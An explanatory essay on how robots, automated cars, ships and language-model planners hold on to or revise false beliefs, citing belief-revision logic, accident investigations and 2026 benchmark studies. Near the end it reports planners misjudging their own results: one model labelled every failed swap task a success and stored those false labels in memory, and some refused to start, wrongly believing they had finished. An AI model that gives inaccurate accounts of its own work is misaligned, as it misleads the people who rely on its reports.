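In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues combine revision and update in one system. The situation calculus is a logical language in which each situation includes the history of actions that led to it. Their program keeps several possible situations, each with a fixed plausibility, and its beliefs are whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. An action changes every situation, which is an update. A sensor reading removes the situations that conflict with it, which can produce a revision.

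In their example, a robot is in room 2 but believes that it is in room 1. The lights are on in both rooms.

| Step | Sensor reading | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | It is in room 1, where the light is off |
| Check the light | On | It is in room 1, where the light is on |
| Check the room | Not room 1 | It is in room 2 and does not know whether room 1's light is on |
| Go to the other room | – | It is in room 1 |
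| Check the light | On | Room 1's light is on |

The first reading came from the light in room 2, but the robot applied it to room 1. Schiaparelli's software made a similar mistake when it used a false attitude to interpret a correct radar distance. Once the robot discovers which room it is in, it also withdraws its conclusion about the light.

Because situations include their history, the program can distinguish a belief that was mistaken from one that was true until the world changed. The fetching robot would need this distinction to decide whether to look for a puddle.

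The system assumes that sensors are accurate. Once a reading removes a situation, the program can never bring it back, much as a particle filter can't recover a location where it has no particles. If a false reading removes the true situation, later readings may remove all the others. The program then believes every statement, and no action can repair its beliefs. Someone also has to decide how plausible each initial situation is. *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2018) notes that the original work offered no very convenient way to do so.

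### Looking for the action that failed

A robot can also resolve a contradiction by revising its record of what happened. Gspandl, Pill and colleagues built a system that does this, described in *Belief Management for High-Level Robot Programs*, using history-based diagnosis. For each action, the programmer lists the ways it can go wrong and the outside events that could occur around it, and assigns each a penalty. When a sensor reading contradicts the robot's beliefs, the program looks for altered histories that would explain the reading.

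The fetching robot's history might be "pick up the cup, fill it, drive towards the table". The program could correct this by assuming that the pick-up failed or that the cup slipped during the drive. It adopts the history with the lowest total penalty and keeps a limited number of alternatives in case later readings contradict it. It then resets all its beliefs to match the chosen history. If the pick-up failed, the program also drops the belief that the cup is full, because there was no cup under the tap.

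Gspandl and colleagues tested the system on simulated delivery robots that had to move three objects around an office with 59 rooms. In every scenario, 40% of pick-ups failed and 20% picked up the wrong object. The team then added failed releases (30%), sensing errors (5%) and people who snatched objects from the robot (20%). The table compares the program with and without diagnosis on 50 missions, each run ten times.

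| Faults | Completed, sensing after every action: plain / diagnosis | Completed, sensing after every third action: plain / diagnosis | Average run time with diagnosis, sensing after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-ups only | 100% / 100% | 31% / 99% | 38 s |
| Failed releases added | 51% / 100% | 20% / 99% | 44 s |
| Sensing errors added | 18% / 96% | 17% / 71% | 75 s |
| Snatched objects added | 6% / 77% | 3% / 52% | 845 s |

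Diagnosis helped most when sensing was infrequent or several kinds of fault occurred together. When there were only pick-up faults and a reading was taken after every action, the plain program also completed every mission, so checking more often may be a less demanding remedy for simple faults.

The test favoured diagnosis in that the simulated action faults and thefts were the same ones the programmers had listed for the system to consider. Gspandl and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to model every possible fault, and leave open how a robot could cope with a fault that nobody had listed.

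### The cost of searching and the trouble with statements

The plain program took about 29 seconds per mission, so diagnosis with all the faults took almost 30 times as long. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of actions. If each action can go wrong in two ways, and at most one of three outside events can follow it, there are 3 × 4 = 12 possibilities per action. Ten actions give 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion histories.

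The search becomes manageable if the program assumes that few faults occurred. For a history of 40 actions, Gspandl and colleagues' formula gives 200 explanations with one fault, at most about 20,000 with up to two, and at most about 1.4 million with up to three. A robot that considers only one or two faults can respond quickly but will miss the correct explanation when three have occurred.

All these methods also require statements, which sensors don't provide. A camera produces pixels, from which a detector might calculate a 96% probability that a patch of the image shows a cup. A program that stores beliefs as statements has to set a threshold, such as 95%, above which it records "there is a cup on the floor" as a fact. Each fact may be reasonable on its own, but if a plan depends on 20 independent facts, each with a probability of 96%, the chance that all of them are true is only 44%.

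The program must also have rules that reveal the contradiction. Gspandl and colleagues' robot has a rule that if its pressure sensor detects a weight, it is carrying an object. If nobody had told the fetching robot that there was only one cup, seeing a cup on the floor would not have contradicted any of its beliefs. The robot would have added a second cup to its list and continued to the table, still believing that it was holding a full cup.

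## What should the machine do while it is unsure?

Correcting a belief takes time, and the machine usually keeps moving in the meantime. In Tempe, Uber's car travelled about 20 m during the one second its software spent rechecking the hazard. The software therefore has to act before it has determined which explanation is right. Every fallback assumes something about the world, so none is a neutral choice.

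| Fallback | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Following traffic can stop, and no ambulance needs the lane |
| Pull over | Nobody is under or beside the car, and the map shows the road's edge correctly |
| Carry on slowly | The sensors will detect any obstacle in time at the lower speed |
| Hover | The drone is clear of obstacles and has enough battery |
| Ask a person | The connection works, and someone is free who can see the relevant evidence |

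### A 1% chance that someone is under the car

Take a car that has just hit something and stopped. Its software gives a probability of 1% that a person is underneath. In this invented example, staying in the lane costs 1, because the car blocks traffic. Pulling over costs 0 if nobody is there and 1,000 if somebody is. The expected cost of pulling over is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Staying put has one-tenth the expected loss of pulling over, even though pulling over would do no harm in 99 cases out of 100. The two options have equal expected loss when the probability that a person is present is 0.1%.

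Many systems pass only the most likely classification from perception to planning. Here the planner would receive "nobody underneath", calculate the expected harm of pulling over as 0, and drive off. It would do the same if the probability of a person were 40%. The decision should change once that probability reaches 0.1%, but the classification doesn't change until 50%, so the planner makes the wrong choice at every probability in between. Passing on the probability would fix this, as would adding a separate warning that a person may be underneath, which switches on at 0.1%.

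The probability also has to be roughly right, and the uncertainty reported by the laser-based filters was not. Few companies could show that their software can tell a 0.1% probability from a 1% one after a collision, because they would need data from thousands of collisions. A fixed rule may therefore be safer, such as Koopman's proposal that the car should not move again until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it.

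The penalties depend on where the car is and on who sets them. If staying stopped in the lane of a dark motorway carries a penalty of 50, the break-even probability rises to 5%, so a car with a 1% chance of a person underneath should pull over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design a car that moved off quickly after a collision.

### Looking before moving

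The car could also check a side camera before deciding. Suppose the check adds a delay penalty of 0.1, and the camera software detects a person under the car 95% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the software raises an alarm, the car stays. Otherwise, the probability of a person falls to 0.05%, which is low enough to pull over.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pull over at once | 10 |
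| Stay in the lane | 1 |
| Check the camera, then decide | 0.66 |

With a detection rate of 80%, the same check would be useless, because a clear picture would lower the probability only to 0.2% and the car should stay in its lane whatever the camera shows. Information is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change the action.

A moving machine should usually slow down while it checks what is ahead. For a car that brakes at 7 m/s², halving the speed from 20 to 10 m/s cuts the braking distance from 29 m to 7 m. Slowing down makes sense even before the car has identified the shape ahead, because it gives the car more room to stop if the shape is a person and delays the passengers by only a few seconds if it is steam from a drain.

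A planner can search for such actions by calculating how bad the outcome of each one would be under every explanation that still fits the readings. If a drone in open air can't tell whether it is 5 m or 15 m above the ground, climbing is safe at either height, but descending 6 m is safe only from 15 m. The planner has to ignore very unlikely explanations, because otherwise some far-fetched possibility would rule out every action. But the cutoff must depend on how much harm would result if the ignored explanation were true, because if the car ignored every explanation with a probability below 2%, it would ignore the possibility that a person is underneath it.

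### Where stopping is no refuge

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so pilots who distrust their airspeed readings first set a pitch angle and engine power known to give a safe speed, then look for the fault. This works because it doesn't use the suspect instrument, but it requires the attitude display and engines to be working.

A lander can hover, but only briefly. On the Moon, hovering for a minute takes about as much propellant as changing speed by 97 m/s. HAKUTO-R's slow final descent used up its fuel. Landing software therefore needs a deadline for resolving conflicting altitude readings, and a rule for which one to use if the deadline passes.

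A car that stops whenever it is unsure may stop on a railway crossing. A train travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 640 m to stop, so the car can't rely on the train stopping in time. If the car becomes unsure while on the tracks, it should creep forward until it is clear of them, even though it has low confidence in the estimate it is using to drive. It is better for the car to wait before the crossing until there is room on the far side.

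### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car can't continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, and that J3016 states it is not a safety standard.

The right kind of stop depends on the setting and the fault, according to *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary published by BSI, the British standards body. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, whereas a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar might halt immediately. Both vehicles have detected a fault, but a car with a persistent false belief may not have, and then nothing would trigger the stop.

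Two other standards are more relevant to the problem. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component failure, such as when the software misreads a scene. The Cruise collision fits this description, since Exponent's investigation identified no hardware or software failure. Under ISO 21448, developers should find the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk, test the result and keep monitoring after release. Under UL 4600, they should produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and the standard lists topics the argument should cover. Under both standards, the developer decides how a car on the road should detect and abandon a wrong model of its surroundings.

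In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel technical regulation, No. 26. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

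The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which does not imply that the risk is as low as possible. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. The car might stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space. Manufacturers must describe how their systems respond to failures, including any redundancy and diversity, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of amendments to the parallel regulation. That description would cover a wrong world model only if the manufacturer or the assessor counted it as a failure. A requirement to recover from a wrong world model would most likely have to come from the safety case, which the manufacturer writes.

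The reporting rules may also miss bad stops. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft did not require a report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. Under that draft, a company would not have had to report a car that misread the road and parked across a cycle lane. Reports of such stops would be some of the best evidence about false beliefs that cause no crash.

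### A fallback with its own evidence

A fallback that is meant to protect against a wrong belief needs its own evidence, which DART's collision avoidance lacked.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, is a well-known way to combine a capable controller with a dependable one. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it.
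- A simple controller can do little more than keep the machine safe.
- A switch lets the complex controller act as long as the simple one could still recover, and hands over before that stops being true.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its simple controller brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The car needs 20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 7), or about 33 m, to stop. The switch therefore has to hand control to the simple controller while a stationary obstacle is still at least 33 m away.

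Simplex protects against a bad controller, but it can fail if the estimate of the car's surroundings is wrong. If the main perception software wrongly places a pedestrian in the next lane and the switch uses that position, the switch calculates that the car's own lane is clear and never hands control to the backup controller. A switch with its own radar would avoid this. It would only have to check for something solid ahead within braking distance, without labelling objects or predicting their paths. The Volvo in Tempe had emergency braking of roughly this kind, but Uber had switched it off.

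The main objection to simple monitors is that they raise false alarms, because a crude test can't distinguish a person from a metal plate in the road. Suppose a monitor brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours and prevents a crash once in 100,000 hours, which is 100 false alarms for every crash prevented. If a crash does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor prevents ten times as much harm as it causes. But if 2% of the false alarms cause an equally serious rear-end crash, the monitor causes two crashes for every one it prevents.

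MCAS, itself a protective function, shows how serious false alarms can be. A monitor can reduce the harm from false alarms by starting with a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator, and braking hard only if the evidence persists. This also delays the full response when a hazard is real.

Independence is no help if the fallback itself is faulty, as Hitomi's safe mode was.

### The Royal Majesty

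A person can also be an independent check if they look at independent evidence. On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the ship's heading and speed, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current.

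From then on the receiver marked its positions as invalid. The autopilot's designers had expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank positions or none at all, so their software did not check for this mark. The software did have an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 m. But both calculations now used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly while the ship drifted away from both positions.

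The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which was working correctly and found the ship's position from radio stations on land. The autopilot could not compare the two receivers. By the end, the ship was 17 nautical miles (31 km) off course, an average drift of about half a knot. The two systems could normally differ by up to a mile in the open sea, so an alarm for disagreement between them would have needed a wider limit. An alarm set at two miles would have sounded after about four hours at the average rate of drift.

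The crew, like the autopilot, had the ship's position wrong for about 34 hours. The officers plotted the position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the error. The receiver's small screen displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, but none of them noticed.

Evidence from outside the ship did reach the bridge on the last evening, and the officers interpreted it to fit the position they believed in or ignored it:

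- The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The radar showed one at the right time, distance and bearing. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west, and glare from the setting sun kept the officer from checking by eye.
- The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track.
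- Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes don't normally see, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer took no action.

The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt. The depth sounder's alarm could have warned the crew up to 40 minutes earlier, but it was still at its harbour setting of 0 m instead of the usual 3 m.

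The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes, which also included poor training and poor design. More vigilance would have helped, but the three officers and the master all read the same GPS position, so they could not catch its error by checking one another. A display of the difference between the GPS and Loran-C positions would have given them an independent check.

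### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ people who advise their cars remotely. Waymo has about 70 of these agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). These agents answer questions and suggest routes but don't steer or brake. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies, found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. The agent then needs time to understand the scene, so remote advice suits a car that has already stopped.

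Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is worth the disruption to traffic. A Waymo car waited in this way in Santa Monica after it hit a student. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had already walked to the kerb with minor injuries, so the case doesn't show how the car would have handled someone trapped underneath.

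A person can also give a car a false belief. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but hit nobody, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

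Waymo had told Senator Markey's office that its software can reject an agent's suggestion. It could do this by treating the agent's answer as another sensor reading. Suppose the car is 90% confident that the bus's signals are active, and agents are right 98% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to about 16%, which is still far too high to drive past a bus full of children. The car could ask a second agent or wait for the bus to leave.

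Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog.

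SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 Waymo cars in the area stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. About 96% of these stoppages ended without anyone having to fetch the car. But one stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a city employee spent 53 minutes on a single call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

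A rough calculation with invented rates shows why the staff could not keep up. If each answer takes a minute and each of 3,000 cars requests help once every two hours, 25 agents are enough. If a power cut makes 829 cars request help every ten minutes, those cars alone need 83 agents. A backup sized for independent failures is not enough when many failures share a cause, as when sensors ice up together or many cars become unsure for the same reason. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software fault in the cars. Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, as Stanford CIS notes, so agents may have to free them in a particular order.

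Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company also told city officials it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. Cars that ask people for help less often should stall less, but people will also have fewer chances to correct a car that has misread a junction. Outsiders can't judge that trade-off, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often people help their cars.

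## Do language-model planners hold on to false beliefs?

Language-model planners choose a robot's next step and leave other software to carry it out. In experiments published in 2026, they held on to false beliefs after observing contrary evidence, and did so far more often when that evidence was an image than when it was text.

### Where the belief is stored

According to *Grounded in Imagination* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026), most planners choose each action directly from their prompt, a growing text of instructions, actions and observations. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot of this type. When the robot grasps a mug, its software adds a success message to the prompt but doesn't change a database entry to "mug in gripper".

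Some planners also write notes. Shaji and colleagues' robot has a scratchpad and a searchable memory of past tasks. Notes can last longer than images in the prompt, which may be removed to make room for new ones. *Seeing in Space* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku could locate objects with a median error of about half a metre while the images were in the prompt. They lost track of the objects once the images were gone, even though a text record of the robot's movements remained. Terra then tended to decline questions about those objects instead of giving a wrong location. That makes a robot search again, which is usually safer than reaching for the wrong place.

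The model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing the prompt, also contain information about the world. Researchers can partly decode them with a small trained classifier called a probe. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with the open model gpt-oss-20b in a grid game with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, their probe was always right about whether it had the key, but identified its exact square only 35% of the time. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but doesn't show that the model uses it. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and still chose to move that way, so a model that ignores an observation doesn't necessarily hold a false belief.

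| | Kalman filter | Typical language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The estimate x | Prompt, notes and activations |
| Stated uncertainty | The covariance P | Usually none |
| Weight of a new observation | The gain, K = P / (P + R) | No formula, and it can differ between text and images |
| Reset | Replace x and set P | Delete or rewrite the text |

An engineer can calculate from P and R how many readings the drone's filter needs to correct a 10 m error, but can only find out by experiment how many observations a language model needs to correct a false belief.

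Li and colleagues' own planner, BeliefAct, does record its uncertainty. It lists questions such as "Where is the chocolate?", each with several possible answers, a probability for each answer, and an action that would test it. If the robot opens the cabinet and finds it empty, the model rules out the cabinet and raises the probability of the shelf. But the model generates the new probabilities itself, so BeliefAct still has no fixed rule for updating them.

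### Four objects moved or turned

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models revise a map of their surroundings. The models explored three connected simulated rooms containing 12 objects. At each step a model could go to a visible object, turn, or look at whatever lay within a 90° field of view. In one version it received text, such as "chair is front-left and near". In the other it received an image of the same layout and reference pictures showing distances and the front of each object. The researchers asked the model to write down a map with the position and facing direction of every object it had seen.

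After the first exploration, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects. The model kept its record of the first visit and had to explore again to identify the changes. This should be easier than a household robot's task, because the robot usually isn't told to look for changes.

| | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying moved objects | 98.4% | 68.0% | 98.8% | 82.5% |
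| Identifying turned objects | 97.9% | 14.3% | 98.7% | 23.9% |
| Position inertia | 12.5% | 34.7% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Orientation inertia | 5.5% | 68.9% | 7.9% | 51.1% |
| Extra steps after seeing the last changed object | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

The identification scores are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses a change or reports one that didn't happen. The last row shows that, with images, the models kept exploring for several steps after all the changed objects had come into view.

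Orientation inertia is the share of turned objects for which the model gives the same facing direction as before. Position inertia is more complicated:

inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is how far the model has moved the object on its map, and σ is the model's typical position error for objects that did not move. θ is the angle between the model's old and new estimates, measured at the object's true new position. If the new estimate errs toward the old one, cos θ is close to 1.

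Suppose someone moves a chair 4 m and σ is 1 m. If the model's estimate of the chair's position stays at the old location, the inertia is 1. If the estimate moves 1 m toward the new location, the inertia is 0.61, and at 2 m it is 0.14. The score is therefore high mainly when the estimate has hardly moved.

The score also depends on how precisely the model locates objects in general. If σ were 2 m, the chair that moved halfway would score 0.61 instead of 0.14. Models locate objects less precisely from images, so the formula may account for part of the gap in position inertia between images and text.

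### Did the models see the change?

A model that can't tell which way a chair faces may give the same wrong answer twice, so an orientation inertia of 68.9% doesn't necessarily show that it is holding on to a false belief. With four possible directions, random guesses would match 25% of the time. A model that always answered "north" would score 100% even with no memory of its first visit.

Zhang and colleagues' other measurements help to separate the two explanations. The table shows how often the models gave the correct facing direction.

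| | When first seen | Final map, before any change | Changed objects, after exploring again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 33.5% | 20.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 43.8% | 32.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.2, text | 100% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 99.9% | 92.5% | 91.8% |

With images, the models were almost as bad at identifying facing directions before anything had changed as they were afterwards, so most of the orientation inertia probably comes from failing to perceive the change. The images contained the information people needed, since three people averaged 96% on the ordinary exploration tests for five image scenes. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 57% on the full set.

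Even with text, GPT-5.2 did not fully revise its beliefs. It identified almost all the moved objects, but its position inertia was 12.5%, meaning that it still tended to place them too close to their old positions.

A cleaner test would show the second set of images to a copy of the model that had never seen the original layout. If that copy identified the new facing direction correctly and the one that had seen the original layout did not, the old belief would be the cause of the error. In *SpaMEM*, Liao et al. (2026) criticise research in this area for often mixing up errors of perception and failures of memory.

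### Correct beliefs that later go wrong

The same models also made correct beliefs less accurate when nothing in the rooms had changed. At every step of the first exploration, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model's map entry for each previously seen object had become less accurate. With images, GPT-5.2's position entries got worse in 44% of these checks and Gemini 3 Pro's in 38%. With text, the figure was 32% for both. The measure counts small shifts as well as large ones, so it doesn't show how much worse the entries became.

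A Kalman filter changes its estimate of a stationary object only when a reading provides information about that object, directly or through a correlation. A language model regenerates the whole map each time someone asks for it, so any entry can change, including those for objects in another room.

Some of these errors may come from writing out the map. The models did slightly worse on spatial questions when they had to write the map before answering, which suggests that it leaves out some information the models could otherwise use. When given the true map, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly.

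Telling a planner to trust the latest observation might reduce inertia but could worsen this opposite fault. Chen and colleagues list what a robot should retain, revise or forget as one of the field's open problems.

### 100 ignored observations

*Seeing Isn't Believing*, by Wang and colleagues, tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-only game about household tasks, so poor vision can't explain the results. In one example, an agent observes a knife on a countertop and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored in its reasoning what it had just observed. The agents were small models that had learned either from expert runs or by reinforcement learning, and those that the researchers trained had 1.7 or 3 billion parameters.

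To measure a belief, they added a yes/no question to the game's history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then took the scores, called logits, that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, and subtracted the "no" score from the "yes" score. Some questions bias the model toward one answer regardless of the facts, so they also subtracted the difference that the same question produced with no history. They reversed the sign if the true answer was "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief.

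Suppose the key is in the box, and the model's logit for "yes" is 1.5 lower than its logit for "no". With no history, the "yes" logit is 0.5 lower. The belief value is then −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1, which counts as a false belief.

| When the researchers asked | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Close to zero |
| After the action, before its result | Strongly wrong |
| After the result | Slightly better, but still wrong |

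The agent formed the false belief as soon as it acted, before it received any result. The kitchen robot made the same kind of error when it assumed that closing its gripper had secured the mug.

The last row is less informative than it seems, because Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent's next written thought ignored the observation. In a separate check, their probe's output matched the agent's next thought 92–96% of the time, so in the selected cases it was almost bound to find a false belief. For the same reason, the 100 cases can't show how often agents ignore observations, although the researchers did find the fault to be common in failed ALFWorld runs.

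After a correct description of the game's state was added to the prompt, the belief values became positive and both types of agent completed markedly more tasks, so the agents could plan from a correct belief. The experiment doesn't show exactly why the description helped. It may have helped because it stated the fact plainly at the end of the prompt, or because it contained more information than the observation the agents had ignored.

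### What causes belief inertia?

Weak vision is the best-tested cause. Like Zhang and colleagues, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared text and images directly in *When Memory Lies*. They gave models written notes about which squares of an icy 8 × 8 grid were safe, changed some squares into holes or back into ice, and asked which notes were out of date. GLM-5.1 had an F1 score of about 0.9 when it received the current grid as text, but only 0.07 with an image. Qwen3.6 scored 0.89 on the same images, so they were readable. With images, GLM-5.1 rejected 4.5% of the notes that wrongly called a hole safe and 5.0% of the notes that correctly called a square safe, so the images had practically no effect on its answers.

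Sun and Zhang also tested how earlier statements influence models. They put the complete, current layout of the grid in the prompt as text and had models cross it. In some runs the prompt also contained the old notes, about 14% of which were out of date. Each figure below is the share of 250 runs in which the model walked into a hole.

| Model | Without notes | With outdated notes |
|---|---|---|
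| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8.0% | 12.0% |

This is strong evidence that a false statement in the prompt can outweigh a correct observation beside it. GPT-4o was good at spotting the outdated notes when asked to check them, but otherwise it often followed them. Its fatal runs with the notes lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for successful runs, which suggests that it followed the notes straight into holes. However, when squares changed during the run, GLM-5.1 did slightly better with the notes than without them.

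False notes don't explain every death either. GPT-4o sometimes stepped into a hole after the software had removed the note calling that square safe. In those runs it had the correct layout and no false note, so the fault was probably in how it chose its next move.

Belief inertia can occur without a long, crowded prompt. When Wang and colleagues cut the history to its last two turns, 95% of their cases still showed it. Those two turns included the agent's own latest action, so this test doesn't rule out that what the agent had just written influenced it.

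The evidence that models expect their actions to succeed is indirect. Wang and colleagues' probes detected the false belief after the action but before the result, which fits this explanation. A direct test would keep the observation the same and change the expectation, for example by telling the agent that half its actions fail.

Training on successful runs could create such an expectation, because a model that learns only from experts rarely sees an action fail. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the agents trained by reinforcement learning practised on their own attempts, including failed ones, and showed the same inertia. Models that were prompted but not trained on the game also ignored observations. To measure the effect of leaving out failed runs, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them.

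### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues measured inertia in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have overtaken. In tests from late 2026, newer models still reached wrong conclusions from adequate evidence, but these tests didn't measure inertia.

*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 250 tasks in simulated buildings, such as counting all the mugs in a home. It checked separately whether the robot had gathered enough evidence and whether its final result was right. The table covers only the tasks in which the evidence passed the benchmark's stricter check.

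| | Wrong despite adequate evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 of 78 (47%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 of 132 (34%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 of 170 (16%) |
| People | 3 of 73 (4%) |

The models could have made these errors by misreading the images, without holding on to any earlier belief. Ran and colleagues' follow-up test on 139 of the questions supports this. Showing the models the relevant images from their own exploration again raised the share of correct answers only from 45% to 49%, so forgetting was probably not the main problem. The models answered 65% correctly with a complete set of views, and 78% when depth measurements and camera positions were added.

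Models also differ in how firmly they hold a theory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that, in puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to settle on a false rule and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but often failed to turn them into a plan.

### Replanning after a failure message

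Planners often change their plans when the software reports that an action has failed. In Shaji and colleagues' household simulation, the robot's tools also reported the reason for a failure, such as an occupied shelf or a gripper that was already holding something. The models tended to revise their plans without human help, though sometimes only after several failed attempts.

ALFWorld may reply to an invalid action only with "Nothing happens", and *RPMS* (2026) argues that such replies let the agent's belief drift further from the truth. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) warns that a model may invent a plausible but wrong cause when it gets no explicit report of success or failure.

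A clear explanation of a mistake may not stop a model from repeating it. In Ran and colleagues' tests, the software could report that the model had tried to pick up a point on the floor or a wall, or that the arm couldn't reach the object. Some models chose another point or moved the robot, then made the same mistake again.

A planner can also respond correctly to each failed action and still be wrong about whether the whole task succeeded. Shaji and colleagues asked their robot to swap a mug and a cube, then compared the model's assessment of the result with the state of the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in all 16 runs, GPT-4.1 in 44% of 81, Qwen3 Coder in 66% of 320, and DeepSeek V3.1 in 76% of 306. DeepSeek V3.1 classified every run as a success, so it was wrong in about 75 of them. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also overestimated their success. The researchers used compressed versions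 of DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Coder, and the compression may have made them less accurate.

In some runs, a model refused to start because it wrongly believed it had already finished the task. A run counted as a failure if the model still refused after ten requests.

The robot saved each verdict in its long-term memory, so a failed run labelled "success" could serve as an example for later runs. Adding memories had no clear effect on overall success, and Qwen3 Coder became slightly worse at the swap. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false success labels were the reason.

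## Why do vision-language-action models carry on after a failed step?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) issues motor commands itself and, unlike a language-model planner, usually gets no message about whether its last step worked. If its gripper closes beside a bowl, the only evidence of the miss is in the next images and the gripper's position reading. In experiments from 2026, some VLAs moved the empty gripper to the target plate after such a miss and opened it there.

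### From images to motor commands

Each time the robot's software queries a VLA, the network receives the current camera images, the instruction and usually the joint and gripper positions. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of commands. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) describes two common ways to produce a chunk. Some VLAs generate commands one after another, as a language model generates words. Others add a smaller network, called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a whole chunk.

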